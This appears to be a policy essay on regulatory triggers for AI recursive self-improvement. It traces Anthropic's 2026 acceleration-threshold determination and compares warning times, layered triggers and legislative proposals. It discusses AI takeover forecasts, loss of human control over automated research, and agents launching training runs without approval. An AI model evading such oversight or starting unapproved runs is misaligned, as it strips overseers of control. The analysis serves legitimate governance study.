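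Conversion times are a more serious problem. Nobody has measured how long a research model needs to produce a dangerous successor, so the figure of 24 weeks is an assumption. The nuclear figures are also estimates, but they rest on chemistry and metalworking that engineers understand, and they are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary. AI conversion times would shrink as models improved, because the models do part of the work, so a reporting interval fixed in law would soon be too long. A regulator could instead base the interval on recent experience, for example by using the shortest gap between a company's last few models and updating it with each new one.

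Nuclear safeguards also look for an act, the removal of material from peaceful use, and AI research may contain no such act. When a company has a model improve the training of its successor, the same work might produce a better medical assistant and a more dangerous hacker. An inspector who saw every log could confirm that the company had done nothing except build its next product. Wohlstetter's complaint applies even more strongly here, because a government that lawfully stores plutonium must still take it out of storage before making a bomb. The limits in the Iran agreement are a closer model for AI than the IAEA's search for diversion, because they restricted the amount of lawful activity regardless of anyone's intentions.

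*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* judged in 2023 that states would probably tolerate less intrusion from AI checks than from nuclear ones, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing. A national regulator can fine a company that shuts inspectors out or order it to stop work, whereas the IAEA could only report Iran to the Security Council.

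## Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold in 2026

No regulator has set deadlines like the IAEA's for AI research. The closest thing to a test of such deadlines is Anthropic's own threshold of a twofold acceleration in progress, which the company spent most of 2026 approaching and declared met in November. Enough dates are public to work out how long each step took.

### The risk reports of February and August

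In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release persuaded METR, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. A company cannot wait for that kind of evidence before it lets a new model do research, because the evidence builds up only while people use the model.

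METR advised Anthropic to publish indicators that would give earlier notice. Anthropic supplied unpublished material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, so outsiders could not check all of METR's reasoning.

The current wording of the threshold took effect on 8 July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its clauses holds, so a crossing has no consequences until Anthropic decides it has happened. Also on 8 July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled what its researchers produced. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also concerns researchers' productivity, which Anthropic's policy explicitly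 separates from the rate of progress.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. In a passage that Brinsa quotes, the company said AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, and that models had saturated its best task-based tests.

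The private version was less definite because Anthropic did not rule out a figure above two, though it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic's old trend on the AECI was 13.6 points a year, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be about 0.4 points a year. METR's later 95% interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, spans about 18 points a year. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so in August it would have been equally easy to defend saying that the threshold had been met or that it had not.

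METR tentatively judged in November that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it considered AI a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

### The system cards and the prospectus

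Anthropic's published estimates rose through the autumn. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the October card for Haiku 5.5. Both figures were lower than the unpublished August estimate, in which Anthropic's own staff had put the speed-up near two. Someone following only the public numbers in September would have thought the company was still well short of its threshold.

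Anthropic made its next statements in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the original of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that it had already been late to notice one, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that this assessment concerned future models and Anthropic had not designated any current model as past the threshold. The company also warned that AI could speed up model development beyond the pace at which the company could develop and test safety measures.

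METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic probably knew the main ones by the time it amended the prospectus, since METR's study had ended on 29 October and the company had the right to redact non-public information before publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from the findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish replied for the company the same day in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, promising a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where it stood against its policy.

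In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company amended the prospectus again and disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model.

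The two statements are compatible because the clause about pace concerns how quickly each model improves on the last, which no one can judge from a single model. A regulator would not have learned of the determination from any one of Anthropic's system cards.

METR's figures may explain why Anthropic relied on a forecast. The policy requires a doubling against two baselines, and METR's central estimates are below two on both. They put Anthropic's October pace at about 1.9 times its old pace and imply that it was about 1.7 times the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that the true figures could exceed two, but an executive who accepted the central estimates could reasonably have said that the company expected a doubling and had not yet observed one.

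### How long each step took

Anthropic did not say when it determined that the threshold had been met. It described the threshold as imminent on 2 November and as met on 10 November, so it presumably decided between those dates.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible crossing to Anthropic's public "not yet" | 15 July to 14 August | 30 days |
| Plausible crossing to METR's published review | 15 July to 5 November | 113 days |
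| Plausible crossing to Anthropic's determination | 15 July to between 2 and 10 November | 110 to 118 days |
| Determination to public notice | Between 2 and 10 November to 10 November | 0 to 8 days |

In the terms of the timing condition, the detection delay was nearly four months and the disclosure delay was at most eight days. The detection delay could have been longer, because the risk report's coverage ended on 15 July and the models could have crossed the threshold earlier. If the researchers who lean towards "not crossed" are right, the detection delay was shorter, and it may have been zero if only future models will meet the condition.

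By the time Anthropic made its determination, it had finished training Models 3 and 4, which were newer than the models whose status METR was disputing.

The share of warning time lost to the four-month delay depends on when full recursive self-improvement arrives. In thezvi's "naive extrapolation", it may be less than a year away from November 2026. If it took the full year, it would arrive about 16 months after the plausible crossing, and the delay would leave 12 months of usable warning. If it arrived eight months after the crossing, the delay would leave four months.

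The disclosure delay was short partly because of luck. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the determination from a securities filing that Anthropic made because it was about to sell shares. Without the share sale, Anthropic would have had no prospectus to amend, and the next scheduled risk report might not have appeared until mid-February 2027, because the reports come three to six months apart. McCandlish's promised report could have come sooner, but he had set no date for it.

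### The duties and the voluntary measures

Most of the duties the policy attaches to the threshold are the roadmap goals on security, logging and safeguard testing. Anthropic plans to have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, in part by examining their internal workings and testing whether its auditing methods can be fooled. Its risk reports must cover all this work, and at least one disinterested outside expert must review them.

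Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes the security and monitoring work as steps the company planned to have taken by the time it reached the threshold. If so, little should have changed when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Little did change, because much of the work was already underway. METR had also reviewed the section on automated research in both of the year's risk reports. The threshold may therefore have done more to make existing work harder to abandon than to start new work. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

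Two other measures affect research more directly. The trial rule described earlier bars staff from using a new frontier model for research into more powerful models during its first 14 days. The other measure is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and usually most computing-intensive stage of building a model. The technology site The Geek attributed the delay to safety concerns. Neither measure is among the steps that Anthropic's policy attaches to the threshold.

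In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a different reason for the company's voluntary actions. Amodei (2026) presents them as showing its belief in five principles he proposes for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The threshold may still have influenced these decisions, since the same executives had the same evidence of rapid progress. But Anthropic could have taken both steps under its old assessment, and the policy would have allowed it to declare the threshold met and take neither.

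The policy's duty to delay development applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead, and Anthropic probably did not have one. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a third quarter in which the company struggled against OpenAI and the practical quality of its models suffered for a time.

It is hard to estimate how much the voluntary measures slow research. Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training about six weeks apart, so a six-week delay might set it back by about one model, and a 14-day bar lasts about a third of the time between models. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because staff can keep doing research with older models during the bar and the company can keep improving a model after pretraining.

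### Whether the threshold worked

On a favourable reading, the threshold worked as intended because Anthropic declared it met on the basis of a forecast. A company that waits for benchmark trends to confirm a doubling is looking at the results of research it has already done. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic made its determination before it had observed the full doubling that its policy describes, and much of the work meant to follow the determination was already underway.

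The weakness of this reading is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without at least those three facts, outsiders cannot later tell whether the forecast was right, or whether Anthropic should withdraw the determination if the expected models fall short.

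Critics can argue instead that Anthropic was late and had a stake in whether it had met the threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company planned to go public that month in what could be the largest share offering ever. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is both a co-founder and the responsible scaling officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company has met a threshold. Anthropic had reworded the threshold only a week before the date the August report applied to.

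It is less clear which answer Anthropic's interests favoured. An investor might worry about a company that has crossed its own danger line, but thezvi reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, the core of the business plan, and an investor who believes in that plan would welcome the declaration. Anthropic also had little to gain from postponing duties it was already largely carrying out, and it had invited METR to take part months before the share sale. The conflict of interest shows more clearly in what Anthropic let the public see, because the August report gave a firmer "no" than the company's own analysis supported, and METR corrected it only three months later.

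A more basic objection is that the threshold measures the pace of research, which is poor evidence of lost human control. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its work, in ways that could make them hard for anyone to understand or control. METR found that people still directed Anthropic's research and that AI mostly assisted them, so the company could pass the threshold with human control largely intact. It could also lose much of that control while computing shortages kept its pace well below double.

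Reliance on AI can also change much faster than the pace of progress. The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model in October estimated their productivity gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from informal polls and may be far too high, but even a rough doubling in a few months suggests that work at Anthropic was changing faster than an index of model capability could show.

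The pace still matters to anyone who needs time to prepare for more capable models, so the objection supports adding a second condition while keeping the first. Anthropic seems to be considering a similar addition. UA.News reports that the company may update its policy to preserve human control over frontier development, because it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Such a clause would need a measure of how well people understand the work, which is harder to define than a rate of progress.

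## Matching triggers to policy actions

Anthropic chose both its threshold and the duties that follow from it. Someone drafting a public rule also has to choose the two together, because the threshold must leave enough time for the action it triggers. Six months of warning is enough for a pause that a company can order in a week, but not for a statute that takes a year and a half.

### Warning time against response time

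Suppose a government fears that a company will build a model able to create its own successors without human help. Assume this happens 12 months after a model passes a test of research ability, nine months after the company starts using the model in its own research, and four months after progress reaches twice its old rate. The regulator learns of the test one month after it is passed, of the internal use three months after it starts, and of the acceleration eight months after it reaches that rate. Each delay includes the time to detect the event and the time to disclose it.

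The response could be a hold the company imposes on itself within weeks, an agency order under existing powers that takes three to six months, or a new statute that takes 18 months. American states needed 11 to 23 months for their recent AI laws. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with the outcome twice as far off. All figures are in months.

| Milestone | Time to outcome | Delay | Usable warning | Company hold | Agency order | Statute |
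|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed test | 12 | 1 | 11 | In time | In time | Too late |
| Internal deployment | 9 | 3 | 6 | In time | In time, with 0–3 to spare | Too late |
| Twofold acceleration | 4 | 8 | −4 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Passed test, outcome twice as far off | 24 | 1 | 23 | In time | In time | In time |
| Internal deployment, outcome twice as far off | 18 | 3 | 15 | In time | In time | Too late |
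| Twofold acceleration, outcome twice as far off | 8 | 8 | 0 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In the upper half, no milestone leaves enough time to pass a statute, so the government can use only powers it already has. In the lower half, a legislature that acts when a model passes the capability test finishes five months early, but one that waits for news of internal deployment finishes three months late.

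Acceleration comes too late as a trigger in both halves of the table, mainly because it takes so long to establish. Better statistics would help a little, but the most sensitive alarm in the earlier CUSUM example took about five and a half months to detect a doubling from a company's internal scores, which would still be a month and a half too late in the upper half. A regulator could use a confirmed acceleration to extend a measure already in force, but not to start one.

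A drafter who distrusts the assumed dates can instead calculate the shortest workable interval between milestone and outcome, which is the delay plus the response time. An order that takes six months is in time only if the outcome comes at least seven months after the test, nine after internal deployment or 14 after the acceleration. For a statute that takes 18 months, the figures are 19, 21 and 26 months.

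Some forecasts are close to these limits. In November 2026, thezvi reports, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months. If the takeover came in six months, an order that takes six months to prepare would take effect just as it happened, even if work began on the day of the forecast. A statute would be too late even if the takeover came in 12 months. Christiano is among the most worried forecasters. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, which would give even the slowest legislature enough time, but a government that plans only for that date would be unprepared for a much earlier takeover.

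### Pairing signals with actions

An early signal is often wrong, so the action it starts should be cheap. Decision analysts express this as a rule for when to act:

probability that the alarm is true × harm the action would prevent > cost of the action

Suppose the feared outcome would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting duty costs $2 million and, by helping officials prepare, prevents 0.1% of the damage, or $100 million. The duty is worth imposing if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being true. A six-month halt to training costs $20 billion and prevents half the damage, so it is worth imposing only if that chance is above 40%. These numbers are invented, but even if they changed a lot, the halt would still require a higher probability than the reporting duty.

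The rule also explains why people who agree on the evidence disagree about what to do. If the damage were $1 trillion, the same halt would be worthwhile at a 4% probability. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake will accept a halt on evidence that someone worried about cyberattacks considers far too weak.

| Signal | What it establishes | Suitable action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
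| A model passes a research test, or a forecast date comes within a year | A company may soon be able to automate more research | Notify the regulator, let outsiders test the model, draft orders | Staff time |
| A more capable model enters research use | The company trusts it with real work | Admit evaluators, log what agents do, wait some weeks before the model works on its successor | Weeks of delay |
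| Staff cannot explain work that AI did, or agents start training runs without approval | People have lost some control of the research | Pause the affected projects, restore human approval | Slower work on those projects |
| Estimated acceleration has a range that includes the threshold | The pace may have doubled | Compulsory access to company data, no larger training run until a review ends | A month or two |
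| Two independent measures confirm the acceleration, and safeguards are lacking | The pace has changed and the company is not ready | Cap the computing power that agents use, halt training of more capable models | Months of lost work and perhaps a lost lead |

Whether a policy action can be reversed matters as much as the burden it imposes. An agency can withdraw a reporting duty in a day, and a company that paused a training run can resume it with some loss. But if a company dismisses its research staff or a rival overtakes it during a halt, lifting the halt will not undo the damage. The harm from a missed alarm can also be irreversible, which is the strongest reason to accept some false alarms in the upper rows.

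The table reserves burdensome actions for confirmed signals, but in the worked case confirmation comes after the outcome. A government that follows the table strictly is therefore protected only if the danger develops slowly. Layered and default triggers can each close part of this gap.

### Layered triggers

In a layered design, each signal starts the preparation for the next action. In the worked case, where months are counted from the day the model passes the test, the regulator learns of the pass in month 1, the company starts using the model in month 3, the regulator learns of this use in month 6, and the outcome arrives in month 12.

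If the agency begins drafting an order only when it hears of the internal use, the order takes effect between months 9 and 12. If it begins drafting after the test but waits for the report of internal use before issuing the order, the order takes effect between months 6 and 7. Drafting early leaves at least five months before the outcome, while waiting to draft could leave none. A false alarm from the test would waste only the drafting time.

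Layered triggers can also shorten delays. If a model passes a capability test, the law could require the company to report any research use of the model within two weeks. That duty has to be in the statute beforehand, because the company deploys the model two months after the regulator learns of the test, which is too soon to add the duty then.

Making every layer depend on the previous one would undo these gains, because a model that never took the test could then enter research use without any consequence. Each later signal should be able to trigger its own action. Relying on the same company figures throughout would also undo these gains, because a single misleading report could then keep every layer from triggering.

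### Triggers that apply by default

A default trigger reverses the burden of proof. The measure applies to every company in a defined group unless the company shows that it is below the line, so there is no delay after a company crosses it. Default and ordinary triggers differ most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From that estimate, a regulator could not have proved that the pace had doubled, and a company could not have proved that it hadn't. The measure would therefore not have started under an ordinary trigger, but would have continued under a default one.

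Defaults also give companies less reason to withhold evidence. A company can weaken the regulator's case under an ordinary trigger by redacting its best evidence, but a default applies unless the company reveals enough, even if only confidentially, to qualify for the exemption.

However, a company may be unable to show with existing methods that it is below the threshold. METR's other assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a strict default at a factor of two might bind every leading company until a better measure exists. That is tolerable if the default triggers a short wait or an outside review, but a halt would be close to a permanent ban. The law should also list the evidence that earns an exemption, such as an independent evaluator's finding that even the upper estimate is below the threshold.

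A planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna would go much further. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Enforcing the ban would not require measuring pace, but a court would have to choose between the broad and narrow definitions of self-improvement. Every leading company would immediately be in breach under the broad definition, but none would be under the narrow one. The criminal penalties make this ambiguity more serious, because companies and engineers would face prosecution under whichever definition the court chose.

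### Rules for standing down

A policy measure needs a condition for ending as well as one for starting. If both conditions used the same threshold, noise in the estimates would repeatedly switch the measure on and off. A regulator could start a measure when the estimated acceleration reaches 2 and end it only after two successive quarters below 1.5.

The baseline must stay fixed in the meantime. Suppose a company's index has been rising by 14 points a year, then starts rising by 28 and continues at that rate. Acceleration remains 2 against the original baseline, but against the previous year it falls back to 1 within two years, and the policy would lapse even though progress had not slowed.

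A model that has passed a research test will not lose the ability, so a measure triggered by the test can end only when safeguards are sufficient. The regulator then has to say which safeguards would be enough, for example that outside attackers fail to steal a model's weights in a month of trying. Without such a standard, whoever imposed the measure can keep it in place as long as they wish. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's own delay to its next training run, which ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety.

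A sunset clause is the simplest alternative and suits actions based on weak signals. For a measure that guards against an irreversible outcome, expiry should depend on an inspection instead of a date.

### What current proposals use as a trigger

Amodei proposed the most detailed scheme in his essay of 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how the scheme's five principles would work. The law would cover only frontier companies, which would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, so two of the triggers come well before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.

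Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to advance its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The trigger is the appearance of a better model, so nobody has to show that research has accelerated. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

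A fixed wait slows a company more as its research gets faster:

time per generation = working time + wait

If each generation needs the previous model's help and takes six months of work, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months and slows progress by a third. If automation cuts the work to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to four months and slows progress by three quarters. However good the models became, a company could complete at most about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, six with 60 days and 26 with 14 days. A company could exceed these limits if it can keep improving its models with older ones, as Anthropic probably can for now.

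The wait also adds to usable warning. In the worked case, an automatic 90-day wait that delayed the outcome by 90 days would increase the warning that internal deployment gives from six months to nine. But if the regulator still learned of the model three months late, the wait would end before anyone could decide whether to extend it, so the company should have to give notice when the wait begins.

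"Significantly more capable" needs a numerical definition, but according to Diario TI the essay does not propose concrete values for its thresholds. If a gain of five points on an index counted as significant, a company could release three models internally, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. If each model were instead compared with the last one that had to wait, the second would be eight points ahead and would also have to wait. The rule should also cover unfinished versions, because a company could otherwise use a model before its training officially ended.

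To control the wider pace of progress, Amodei would block "training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He prefers this to limits on computing power and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency. The agency could then revise them as tests saturate, but Congress could also pass the law without settling the hardest question, which is where to set the thresholds.

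Some critics want no threshold. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban avoids the problem of deciding when to lift restrictions, but an inspector would still need a test for whether a model in training would be superintelligent.

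Under the proposal in a paper that GovAI published in September 2026, companies would report a set of indicators: how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Governments would set concrete safety requirements for continued development and limit how fast capabilities can grow. The paper's summary gives no number for either. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so a speed limit has some support inside the companies it would bind. The paper also recommends that automated research take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no connection to the internet. A regulator could apply that requirement as soon as a model is first used for research, since it limits damage without stopping the work.

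*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A trigger based on configurations would depend on how a company arranges its research. It might apply, for example, when an agent can choose an experiment, start the training run and judge the result with no person in between. An inspector could check this in the company's permission settings without testing a model's capabilities. But the same arrangement could be harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one, so the trigger would probably need a capability condition as well.

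Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger that tests people instead of models. In a comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, the staff must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and be familiar with the findings. They need not explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. If they fail, work on the contribution and any release that depends on it stops until they have fixed the problem and the auditors have checked the fix. Repeated failures suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to roll back affected releases. Staff can appeal.

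The audits would check human understanding, which Anthropic's threshold leaves out. Because they cover only a sample of contributions, the number of audits matters. If staff cannot explain one contribution in ten, five random audits have a 41% chance of finding at least one failure, and 20 audits have an 88% chance. If auditors wrongly fail 2% of sound work, 20 audits also have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, which is a good reason for the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues support their case with data from leading open-source AI projects, where the volume of code has grown and human reviewers comment less per line. Reviewers inside the companies may behave differently.

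A simpler policy would use rank instead of thresholds. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who suggested that the laboratory with the top model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard opposes slowing self-improvement, but offered this as the consistent policy for people who want to slow it. He argues that the frontier would, by definition, not advance and that no company would gain too much power. The first claim is less convincing, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier under a new leader. A company could also avoid the restriction by keeping its best model secret so that it is not ranked.

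### Objections to triggers

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that fear of self-improvement is leading to policies that treat the use of AI to improve AI as a disease. Acceleration isn't itself a harm, and the same abilities have good and bad uses. A model that designs chemicals might yield new materials, and one that finds software flaws reveals weaknesses that hostile states may already know about. Companies also rely on capable AI to monitor their agents, secure their systems and study alignment, so banning the use of AI to build better AI could make safety work far harder.

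This is a good objection to a halt based on pace alone, but it is much weaker against less restrictive actions. Ball supports embedded evaluators, incident disclosure, strong cybersecurity and audits, and he wants laws that keep people in actual control of AI development. A trigger based on lost human understanding fits his position better than one based on speed, though faster progress still leaves less time to respond. A wait like the one Amodei proposes would also let people use the new model for medicine or materials, while a blocked release would not.

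Amodei's wait exempts safety research, but the exemption is hard to define because, as Ball notes, interpretability and alignment research can also improve capabilities. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could review the doubtful cases, but would have to rely on judgment, as the company does now.

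Another objection is that companies will game whatever a rule measures. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He observes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. In this view, tests and audits may also lack enforcement power. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see when it starts.

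Matching actions to signals reduces the incentive to cheat, since a company has little reason to cheat its way out of a reporting duty. More burdensome actions need outside measurement and a second indicator, and legal liability also helps. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic really did move the date, because the delay also appears in the company's prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law could attach the same risk to reports on research automation. These measures would not expose a company that misleads itself, for example by tuning its models to the tests without admitting it.

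The remaining objection is that a trigger binding only one company or country gives its competitors an advantage. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American adds that the laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's condition "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse.

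A federal law answers the objection among American companies because it binds all of them at once, but there is only a partial answer between countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation in full and Chinese developers did not wait, the delays to two generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei estimates and that this weakens the China argument. If Mowshowitz is right, the United States can wait several times and stay ahead, but both are estimating a lead that depends on models neither country has released.

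GovAI recommends international agreements to slow progress if needed, with verification tools developed in advance. Those tools do not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. A law could instead suspend the waiting period whenever a foreign rival's capabilities came within a set margin of American ones, but then a foreign company could get an American safety rule lifted by announcing strong benchmark scores.
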